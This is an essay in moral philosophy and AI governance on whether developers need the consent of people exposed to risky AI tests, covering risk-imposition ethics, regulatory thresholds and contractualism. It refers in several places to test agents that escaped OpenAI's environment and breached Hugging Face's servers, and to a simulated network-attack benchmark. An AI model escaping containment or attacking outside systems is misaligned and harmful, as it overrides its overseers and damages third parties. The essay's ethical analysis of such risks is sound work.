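On one view in moral philosophy, OpenAI had already wronged Hugging Face a few days before the breach of July 2026, when it resumed tests that put outsiders at risk without asking any of them. This would have wronged Hugging Face even if no agent had escaped. If this view is right, a developer needs agreement beforehand from the people a dangerous test puts at risk, and can't defend the test by pointing out that nothing bad happened.

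### Why a risk can wrong someone it never hurts

The usual example is Russian roulette. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, imagines someone who loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the man never learns what happened. Borrowing a term from Judith Jarvis Thomson's essay "Imposing Risks", Smith calls this "pure" risk imposition because it causes neither injury nor fear. It still looks like a violation of the sleeper's rights. No amount of enjoyment could justify it, a witness could rightly use force to prevent it, and the state could rightly punish it.

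But it isn't obvious which right the shooter infringed, since the sleeper suffered no injury. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the simplest answer, which is that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. He calls this the Risk Thesis. Finkelstein, in *Is risk a harm?*, goes further and argues that exposure to a risk makes a person worse off even if no injury follows. This is harder to believe of someone who sleeps through the event, but the argument about consent doesn't depend on it. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, describes a drunk driver who narrowly misses a pedestrian, and points out that the driver can plausibly wrong the pedestrian whether or not the risk itself was a harm. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, whose work Jotwell reviews, also looks for an explanation of why risking is wrong that doesn't rely on later injury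 or distress.

Consent can make an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person it affects. MacLean (2012), in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values*, observes that informed consent distinguishes employment from servitude and life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. The surgery is physically the same with or without consent, but a patient who has agreed to it has no complaint about being cut.

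The full argument therefore has four premises. People have a right that others not impose a risk of serious harm on them. They can waive this right by consenting. Without consent, imposing the risk is impermissible, even if it greatly benefits other people. And AI developers impose such risks on people who have not consented.

The view depends mostly on the claim that only consent can justify exposing people to risk, and Russian roulette supports that claim only partly. The shooter gains nothing except amusement, whereas an AI company can point to new medicines and useful software. McCarthy, drawing on Thomson, also gives a case that counts against the claim. Someone suddenly needs a small amount of a drug to stay alive, and the only supply belongs to a person who is away on holiday. It is clearly permissible to take the drug without asking, even though the owner has a right to it and the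 taker will owe compensation.

A supporter of prior agreement can accept this and still have a strong case. McCarthy allows that some burdens may be too great for any benefit to justify, and he thinks it is normally wrong to expose someone to high levels of radiation, whatever good would come of it. If advanced AI carries a comparable chance of killing people, its benefits to others wouldn't justify imposing that chance on someone who refuses it. The argument then depends on how large the chance is, which people who study AI disagree widely about.

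### Who makes this argument about AI

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the fullest recent version of this view in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He describes a taxi driver who reaches an opening drawbridge and asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump it. A successful jump would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance that everyone in the car will die. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought were at stake.

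OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and neither it nor any later model has caused a catastrophe on that scale. This is some evidence that the risk was small, but it doesn't settle whether the company was entitled to take it. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable", and the test went ahead anyway. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but those in charge did not know this when they made the decision on behalf of everyone alive.

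Häggström argues that every difference between the taxi case and Altman's makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is unknown, the number of lives is far greater and nobody asked. But the benefit is also far greater than five minutes, and the people at risk may share in it. Judging how much stronger the duty becomes therefore requires comparing the risks and benefits, which his example was meant to make unnecessary.

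Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses the philosophers' example of Russian roulette. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). In a podcast interview summarised in TeamDay's *Stuart Russell*, he added that they do so "without our permission".

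Smith shows why it is a weak defence for AI companies to say that, unlike the shooter, they have no wish to endanger anyone. Suppose a man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play a very low-risk form of roulette on his neighbour. He only wants the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who wants to create the danger. Likewise, a company that knowingly imposes a risk for the sake of something else can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't want the risk. It can say that what it offers is worth much more than toast, and Russell's comparison is less persuasive on this point.

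In New Delhi, Russell accused governments of a "total dereliction of duty". He believes that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to stop racing but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. In a Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), he demands that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, come only when scientists are convinced it is safe and the public broadly accepts it, though he does not ask for every person's consent. He would also make companies prove safety, but he admits that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aircraft.

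The journalist Sigal Samuel relies on a Roman proverb, "What touches all should be decided by all". In *Objection 1*, Samuel (2024) denies that people consent to AGI by using a chatbot, and she distinguishes AGI from narrow tools such as translation software, which many people want. She wants the public to have a say on broad matters, such as whether some kinds of AI should exist at all, but doesn't expect it to settle the details of AI policy.

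Her precedents include the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, which governments negotiated on behalf of their citizens. She also mentions the pause in certain genetic experiments that researchers imposed on themselves around the Asilomar conference of 1975. These are good examples of people choosing not to build something dangerous, but the exposed individuals did not give consent in any of them.

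Others want the public to vote on technologies that affect everyone. In a February 2026 *Crossed Wires* column for Daily Maverick, Steven Boykey Sidley quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who claims that leading AI executives privately see a 20% chance of human extinction and asks, "Did they ask us?" Harris names none of the executives, so the figure is weak evidence of what they believe. Sidley concludes that the public should have such a vote, but concedes that he has no idea what the ballot paper would ask.

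The demand with the most support is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, counted more than 50,000 signatories that autumn, including five Nobel laureates and prominent figures from the political left and right. One of the AI scientists who signed wanted the public to have "a much stronger say", according to Fortune (2025).

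In the accompanying announcement, the institute complains that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent", but the condition for lifting the ban is only buy-in. Support from three-quarters of a population could reasonably count as strong buy-in, which would leave the remaining quarter exposed to a risk they had rejected. The one-sentence text does not specify how to measure support, or whether one country's support would be enough. It does put the burden of proof on developers, since the ban stays in place until both conditions hold. The requirement of scientific consensus also guards against the public approving something dangerous because it has misunderstood the risk.

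None of these campaigners asks for the individual consent that a surgeon must get from a patient. Samuel and Russell want broad public agreement, Sidley wants a vote, and the signatories want a ban until support is strong. Their demands mostly concern AGI or superintelligence, so a developer could meet all of them and still run a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach. The moral argument is broader, because a company whose servers an agent might attack can object that nobody asked it, whether or not superintelligence is ever built.

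### The paralysis objection

Without some limit, a right against risk would make ordinary life impossible. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, and even someone making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. If everyone exposed to these risks had to agree first, nobody could drive or use a toaster. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

Requiring those exposed to agree first creates the most difficulty for people who think rights can never give way. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick struggled with this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A summary from Stockholm University attributes his difficulty to his treating rights as absolute and taking the right against a risk to be as strong as the right against the harm itself. He considered letting people take risks and compensate those whose rights they violate, or banning all risky actions,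 but neither solution is entirely satisfactory. A ban would also be unfair to the people who need to act, and Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, looks for principles that respect both their rights and those of the people they endanger.

Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two ways for a defender of rights to respond to the problem. One, which Thomson suggested, is to set a threshold so that only larger risks violate anyone's rights. This permits everyday acts such as making toast and forbids playing Russian roulette on someone. It resembles the military's practice of requiring concurrence only for Serious and High risks.

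Smith shows how a threshold can give the wrong result. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-500,000 chance of death. A man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder and fires at his neighbour. The risk is one in 600,000, below the threshold, but the neighbour would surely still have a right to stop him.

A threshold also gives a strange result when a risk is spread over many people. In an example of McCarthy's that Smith develops, a man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbour, who would then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving a harmful dose. Or he can dump it in a river, where a million people downstream would each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, he violates the neighbour's rights by using the pond but violates nobody's rights by using the river.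 Yet if the risks downstream are independent, the chance that somebody there is harmed is nearly two in three.

Many AI risks to third parties resemble the river case. An escaped agent poses only a tiny risk to each computer owner, even when it is likely to attack somebody. Extinction is a more extreme case. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, although no individual faces a greater risk than the people on the river. He doesn't treat this figure as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether it makes sense to multiply a very small probability by a very large loss.

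MIL-STD-882E partly avoids this problem because its scale measures how likely a mishap is, rather than how likely it is to harm a particular person. If the chemical could kill, dumping it in the river would be a High risk. A threshold for AI would need to work the same way, or a developer could avoid needing agreement by spreading the danger across enough people.

The other response is to drop the idea that rights are absolute and weigh each risk against its benefits. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk as the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good an action must do to be permissible. An ordinary drive therefore needs little justification, while speeding needs a good reason, such as taking a critically injured person to hospital. Spreading a risk over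 more people does not make the pollution easier to justify, because polluting the river infringes the rights of a million people instead of the one person at the pond.

Smith objects that, on this view, if making toast infringes the neighbours' rights and a wish for toast is enough to justify it, those rights count for almost nothing. A bigger difficulty for anyone who wants prior agreement is that once benefits can justify a risk, a developer may proceed without asking whenever the benefits are large enough. A later section covers a rival view based on this point. McCarthy's approach supports requiring consent only where the burden is too heavy for any benefit to outweigh.

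Nozick suggested that driving also differs from roulette because it has value for society and is a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts that being normal makes much difference. Toasting bread would be innocent even if few people owned a toaster, and a society that played roulette on its members by long tradition would still be doing wrong. AI chatbots have quickly become part of everyday life, but their familiarity is no evidence that the risks of building their successors are acceptable.

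Smith himself proposes rethinking risk instead of rights. He distinguishes risk as probability from a kind of risk linked to normalcy, which seems to involve whether the harm would be an abnormal outcome of the action. For example, a house fire caused by making toast would be a freak event, but a loaded gun going off would not. The distinction might also help with AI tests, since the May escape made it harder for OpenAI to call the July escape a freak event.

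Compensation can also weaken the paralysis objection, as it does in the case of the borrowed drug. It suits some AI harms well, since OpenAI could pay Hugging Face for the cost of its investigation and repairs. But nobody can repair a death, and after extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (Hayenhjelm, 2018) considers whether a principle based on what people can repair could be strict enough to prevent large-scale catastrophes without halting desirable progress.

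The paralysis objection therefore defeats the claim that every imposed risk needs consent, but it does not rule out a narrower rule requiring prior agreement when the harm would be severe and irreversible. Driving can kill too, but most people who face its risks also benefit from it, and they impose similar risks on one another. A person in a country without access to an AI model imposes no comparable risk on the company that built it.

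### From individual consent to agreement by a representative

Even the narrower rule has a practical problem when the risk falls on everyone. Häggström accepts that giving each person a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people, including much of the technology that has made societies rich. If only one person in a million objected to an AI model, 8,000 people could each stop it. He also cites Hansson's point that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

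Häggström concludes that companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and a well-informed electorate, and in August 2025 he saw neither. But elections are national, so even an ideal one in the United States would not obtain the consent of people elsewhere who face the same risk.

At least one industry leader has recognized that the complaint has merit. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of acting without permission or consent. It quotes his early idea of having people elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that as an outsider he would want to know why these particular people got to decide what happened to him.

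The philosopher Douglas MacLean examined the move to representatives in *Risk and Consent* (1982). He starts from decisions that a central authority has to make for everyone, such as how safe is safe enough. He thinks the consent of those affected is the most promising way to justify such decisions, and that appeals to justice, rights or efficiency are unlikely to achieve much. But actual consent is impossible to obtain from large numbers of people, so he turns to other kinds of consent and to what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models, each able to justify more than the one before but also more controversial.

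MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, calls these models "indirect consent" and applies the problem to regulators. A legislature creates an agency to decide which risks are acceptable, but does not let it do whatever it likes. The agency must somehow show that its decisions rest on the consent of the governed, even when the governed disagree.

The military's user representative gives indirect consent. A similar arrangement for AI would avoid the paralysis of seeking an answer from eight billion people, because one office could give it. It would also keep part of what makes consent valuable, since the developer would have to explain the risk to someone outside the company and could not approve its own conduct.

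The greatest loss when a representative agrees on others' behalf is the individual's ability to refuse. A patient can decline an operation whatever other patients choose, but when a representative accepts an AI risk, everyone represented is exposed, including those who would have said no. This matters morally because a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits an assault, even if another patient has signed the form. A representative's agreement can show that a decision was fair or that the right people made it, but it doesn't remove the objector's complaint as the objector's own consent would.

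A representative also has to give one answer for people whose attitudes to risk differ enormously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, calls the highest chance of AI-caused extinction that a person would accept their "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI could save humanity from other dangers. Many people would find this shockingly high. Häggström doesn't reveal his own parameter, but he thinks the actual risk is already well above 10%. No single answer could reflect all these positions, and an average would misrepresent nearly everyone.

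Separate agreements can easily add up to a total risk nobody would have chosen. Häggström warns that the same 2% risk might seem acceptable for one model and then again for each of its successors and competitors. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of survival falls below half after 35 releases. The military's separate acceptances have the same problem unless someone also tracks the total. A representative would therefore need to know what risks people had already taken on before agreeing to another.

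Agreement is even weaker when it comes from an imagined reasonable person, because nobody has actually agreed. Asking what a reasonable person would accept can be a good way to judge whether a risk is fair, and some philosophers consider that sufficient. But it gives the people exposed no chance to refuse, and those answering for them may be the ones who want to proceed. An actual representative is better in this respect, provided that the representative can refuse and is not accountable to the developer.

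If a legitimate representative agrees and the risk is worth taking, going ahead may be permissible even though some people still object. On McCarthy's account, the objectors keep their rights, and a developer that harms one of them may owe compensation, just as the person who took the drug did. Compensation is a reasonable substitute for the chance to refuse when the harm is a breached server, but not when a person dies, so the case for asking first is strongest where the possible harm is death.

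## The view that a public authority should decide for the exposed

One view is that a public authority, such as a regulator acting under a law that an elected legislature passed, should decide how much danger a developer may impose on others. On this view, OpenAI had no right to decide alone how much danger Hugging Face should face in July 2026, but it didn't need Hugging Face's agreement either. Drivers obey a speed limit instead of asking pedestrians for permission, and pedestrians who think the limit is too high can campaign or vote for a lower one. If the state already represents people in this way, a developer that keeps within the state's limits has the only agreement it needs.

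A limit may also protect people better than their own agreement would. What people agree to depends on how much they know and how badly they need what they get in return, so a poor town may accept a danger that a rich one would refuse. A limit protects both towns equally, and it covers people whom nobody could have found and asked beforehand. But nobody can refuse a particular risk that falls within the limit. This is easier to accept if an authority has actually set a limit and answers to the people at risk.

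### Commercial spaceflight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial space launches in the United States. Its *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006) are meant to give the general public an acceptable level of safety and to make the people on board aware of the risks.

Under 51 U.S.C. 50905, the operator must obtain written informed consent from each passenger, whom the law calls a space flight participant. According to the FAA, the operator must describe the risks, including the safety record of that type of vehicle, and disclose that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe. Under the regulation, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, passengers must also have a chance to ask questions. The consent they sign must name the specific vehicle.

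This is real consent, like the consent a surgeon needs, but its value depends on the information passengers receive. Mondaq's *FAA's Informed Consent Rules Leave Space Tourists Flying Blind* criticizes uneven disclosure of radiation exposure, for which some operators give probabilities while others mention it only as a possible complication. Two passengers facing the same danger can therefore sign similar forms with very different ideas of what they have accepted.

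A family living under the flight path signs nothing. Instead, an operator may start a flight only if the risk to the public is within the limits in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, part of the federal launch regulations:

| Group | Expected casualties in the whole group, per launch | Any one person's chance of becoming a casualty, per launch |
|---|---|---|
| The public | At most 1 in 10,000 (1 × 10⁻⁴) | At most 1 in 1,000,000 (1 × 10⁻⁶) |
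| Neighbouring operations personnel | At most 2 in 10,000 (2 × 10⁻⁴) | At most 1 in 100,000 (1 × 10⁻⁵) |
| Passengers | No numerical limit, but written consent | No numerical limit, but written consent |

A casualty is a death or serious injury. Neighbouring operations personnel are people whose jobs require them to be at the launch site or an adjacent one, but who take no part in the launch. The limits for the public exclude them, and people in aircraft have a separate limit. The collective limit for the public is the same as in an earlier launch rule, LegalFix's *Section 417.107*.

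Suppose a rocket's path crosses a district of 200,000 people, and each resident has a one-in-a-billion chance of becoming a casualty. Each resident's risk is a thousandth of the individual limit. But the expected number of casualties is 200,000 × 0.000000001, or 0.0002, which is twice the collective limit. Even if no resident objects or knows about the launch, the operator may not proceed until it has at least halved that number, perhaps by choosing another path or a time when fewer people are outdoors.

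Using both limits also solves the puzzle of the pond and the river, in which a polluter could escape a threshold by spreading the danger over more people. A regulator that applied the launch figures to chemicals would forbid dumping in either place. Dumping the chemical in the pond would exceed the individual limit a thousandfold. Dumping it in the river would just meet that limit, but the one expected casualty downstream would be 10,000 times the collective limit.

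But the limits apply to each launch separately. Someone living beside a busy spaceport who was exposed at the individual limit 100 times in a year would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000. Section 450.101 sets no yearly maximum, so the yearly risk can grow as launches become more frequent, much as Häggström's 2% risk grows with each new AI model.

How a regulator groups risks matters for the same reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a GovAI study, describes how the FAA once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. The total permitted risk hardly changed, but an operator could now run a higher risk from debris if it kept the other two low.

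The people under the flight path also depend on the FAA to resist industry pressure, which is difficult for an agency legally required to promote commercial launches as well as protect the public. The *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, from a committee advising the FAA on licensing, recommends a review of the risk criteria. A review could tighten or loosen the limits. To loosen them, the FAA would have to change a published number, whereas a private company can become more tolerant of risk without outsiders noticing.

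### Stricter limits for people who did not choose the risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive also gives the public more protection than people at work. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

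Koessler and colleagues explain that under ALARP, a company can normally stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This is stricter than the military duty, which cost and schedule can limit. A British employer who cited a budget shortage would still have to show that the safety gained was worth far less than the money.

The difference between workers and the public seems fair, since workers receive wages and training and have some choice about their jobs. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Science* in 1969 that the public draws a much sharper distinction. He compared death rates from activities such as hunting, skiing and flying with estimates of their benefits, and concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that offer the same benefit.

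Starr's figure has not held up well. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reworked his data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions behind them. He also assumed that a society finds acceptable whatever risks it has lived with, although people may not have known about those risks or been able to avoid them. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly instead. Their respondents did want stricter standards for involuntary risks, but later work suggested that much of the difference comes from dread and the possibility of many deaths at once, which often accompany involuntary risks.

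We can therefore be more confident in the direction of Starr's claim than in his factor of 1,000. Regulators don't need a factor that large in any case. The British limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and the individual launch limit is ten times stricter for the public than for neighbouring personnel.

Authorities can set very different limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British commission considered a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, a Swiss federal office set the limit at 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Some of the gap may reflect the different activities, but no calculation can produce a single correct limit. A limit expresses how much danger a society will accept for a benefit,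 which is a good reason to want someone accountable to choose it.

### Who should set the limit for AI

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit on risk, and call them "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". They use "risk threshold" to mean a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, as in the launch rules. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. The researchers prefer regulators mainly because the harm from an AI system may fall on people outside the company, so companies have worse incentives to choose a limit that is good for society. They add that a company is less likely to talk itself into accepting a risk if the limit was fixed before anyone estimated the risk.

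Koessler and colleagues suggest that when a model exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify the regulator, which could have the power to veto the decision to go ahead or might have to approve it first. The public could contribute through consultations, as it did when the US nuclear regulator set its safety goals in 1983. Koessler and colleagues mention the consent of the people affected as one of several possible criteria for accepting a risk, but they don't pursue it.

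Aviation already works roughly like this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that the FAA, not the aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

No authority has set an equivalent figure for AI. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) find that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Engineers would then use statistical tests to establish an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate. The advantage is that the people who test the system would no longer decide how safe it has to be.

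Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on a car's automatic braking system, and the method suits that kind of product well. It measures how often random disturbances to the input lead to errors, and they do not claim that it covers deliberate attacks. The agents in OpenAI's July test were looking for weaknesses, so Hugging Face would have learned very little from such a certificate about the danger it faced.

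*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that regulators set society's risk tolerance through "democratically legitimate processes". To illustrate the format, it gives a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit every year, such damage would be more likely than not within seven years, so the choice of limit needs public scrutiny.

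Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent attempt in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For cyberattacks, they multiply the expected number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm a successful attack causes. They calculate this with and without AI assistance, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. Their benchmark is $1 billion, a figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk.

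Anterola and colleagues estimate that the developer of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of what unrestricted public access would create to stay below California's figure. This implies that unrestricted access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. But they chose many of the inputs themselves and call the percentages illustrative. California's figure is also an imperfect benchmark for their annual estimate because it applies to a single incident.

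They therefore base their proposed minimum standard on a test result instead. Stronger safeguards would become mandatory once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a fixed amount of computing. No model managed this before 2026, when GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. A regulator could check this result much more easily than a dollar estimate, but the result would show only that the danger had increased, not whether the remaining risk to outsiders was acceptable.

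### Whether anyone can measure the risk

A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a developer has exceeded it. Launch operators have records of earlier failures and can estimate where debris would fall and how many people live there. Section 450.101 requires a statistically valid analysis with results at least as cautious as past mishaps and tests would suggest. AI developers have far less evidence. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data on humans losing control of an AI system, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any numerical standard.

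Expert judgment can fill the gap only partly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of the 24 AI risks they considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date. Much of this difference could come from definitions, since the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, while one of the tournaments required 800 million deaths. Even so, a regulator trying to enforce a 1% limit would struggle to tell from these figures whether AI exceeded it.

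Regulators would also have to define precisely the event whose probability they are assessing. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the probability of harm in one conversation with an AI system can be tiny while the probability of harm somewhere during the year is high. If one conversation in a billion caused serious harm, a service with a billion conversations a day would average one case a day. A company that reported only the probability per conversation would mislead people, even though the figure was accurate. The launch rules avoid this by limiting both individual and collective risk.

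Companies have an incentive to produce low risk estimates when those estimates determine whether they meet a limit. Koessler and colleagues recognise this and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. The military system already has this problem, since the program that needs a risk accepted also rates it, but the problem is worse for AI because there is less data to contradict an optimistic estimate. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, mainly by helping companies and regulators decide where to set capability thresholds.

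Another part of the launch rules suggests a way to set a limit without knowing how likely a failure is. Operators must protect people in areas they do not control from events with severe consequences. One permitted way is to show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The operator can't satisfy this test by arguing that the failure is unlikely.

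An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to assume that its agents will escape from their test environment, and to limit what they could reach if they did. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to put a second, independent barrier between its July agents and the open internet. The rule would work best for tests, where the developer controls the surroundings. It would help less with a model already on sale, or with a system so capable that nobody can predict what it would do after escaping.

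### What an authority can do under current law

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

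A withdrawal could amount to a binding refusal, but it comes after release and cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded. A model can go on sale without the Commission's approval, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before then. The July breach came mostly from an unreleased research model, so even a European regulator might have had little power over that test.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds define which harms count but don't limit how probable such a harm may be. As Anterola and colleagues note, the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing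 a standard common to all developers. In this respect, SB 53 enforces a developer's commitments without assessing whether they protect people well enough.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version appears to have dropped this ban. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, SB 813, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits, but certification would have been voluntary. A certifier that depends on developers for its income might also be easier to influence than a public agency.

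Six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and President Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police", according to the Associated Press.

None of these measures gives an official the task of accepting or refusing a particular AI risk on the public's behalf before exposure begins. The FAA does this for launches when it sets the limits and licenses operators. For AI, the company makes the initial decision, and a public authority can at most intervene afterwards.

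A legislature that has never considered a particular test can't have decided that its danger was acceptable, so a developer would have a weak argument if it replied that the state accepted the risk by choosing not to forbid it. Even the Air Force's interim procedure, which treats silence as acceptance, begins with a notice to the officials who could object. OpenAI's accounts of the July test mention no such notice to any public authority. The argument that the state should decide for the exposed therefore supports giving a regulator the power to decide, but does not justify what AI companies do now.

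### People in other countries

A regulator with that power would still answer mainly to its own citizens. This matters less in spaceflight than it might, because the launch limits cover "all members of the public". Section 450.101 does not restrict this to Americans, so people abroad seem to count as much as Americans do. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must compensate other countries for damage its space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault. The US government therefore has a financial reason to care about foreigners, even though they cannot vote in its elections.

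AI has no comparable treaty, and the area at risk is harder to define. US nuclear regulators consider the individual risk to people within one mile of a plant and the risk to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think an AI threshold may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since a cyberattack can reach almost any connected computer. A national regulator could adopt such a threshold on its own and protect people in every country. But people abroad would have no say over the officials who set it, so the claim that the state already represents the exposed would not be true of them.

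## The view that agreement is not needed if the risk can be justified

A farmer in Kenya will probably never have a say in whether a company in California runs a dangerous AI test, either directly or through someone she elected. Some moral philosophers think the test could still be permissible, as long as the company could justify the risk to her, even if it never asks for her agreement. Under this view, developers would not need anyone's signature, but they could be barred from running tests that a government would allow, because a law that most voters support may still treat one person unfairly.

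### A principle nobody could reasonably reject

The best-known version of this view is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other*. In this theory, an action is right if it is allowed by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains that people may reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own lives. They cannot appeal to the total amount of good in the world. Contractualists therefore compare complaints one at a time and choose the action whose strongest individual complaint is weakest.

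Suppose we can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. A contractualist would save Ann, because no one with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, would let her die if that spared enough people a headache.

This feature of contractualism protects small groups that bear a risk for the benefit of a larger group. Under it, OpenAI could not answer Hugging Face's complaint about the July 2026 breach by adding up small benefits to millions of customers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies the same standard to the design of AI systems. Developers would have to justify a system's goals to each stakeholder on grounds that none could reasonably reject, and where people use the system to exercise power over others, the system's standards would have to be legitimate as well as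 fair.

But Ann's illness is certain to kill her, while a developer rarely knows who will be hurt or whether anyone will. Contractualists disagree about how to assess a complaint in such cases.

### Prospects beforehand or harm afterwards

Rüger explains the disagreement with an example from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

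| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Strongest complaint, judged beforehand | Strongest complaint, judged afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each has one permanently paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 children whom we can already identify die | Certain death | Death |

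On the *ex post* approach, we look for the strongest complaint anyone would have in the outcome. Vaccine 2 would kill about 1,000 children, and it is virtually certain to kill at least one. A child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child whose leg is paralysed, so we must choose Vaccine 1. On the *ex ante* approach, which Frick defends, we look at each child's prospects before we act and discount the harm by its improbability. A 0.1% chance of death is a much weaker complaint than a certain paralysed leg. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. Scanlon took the ex post approach but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

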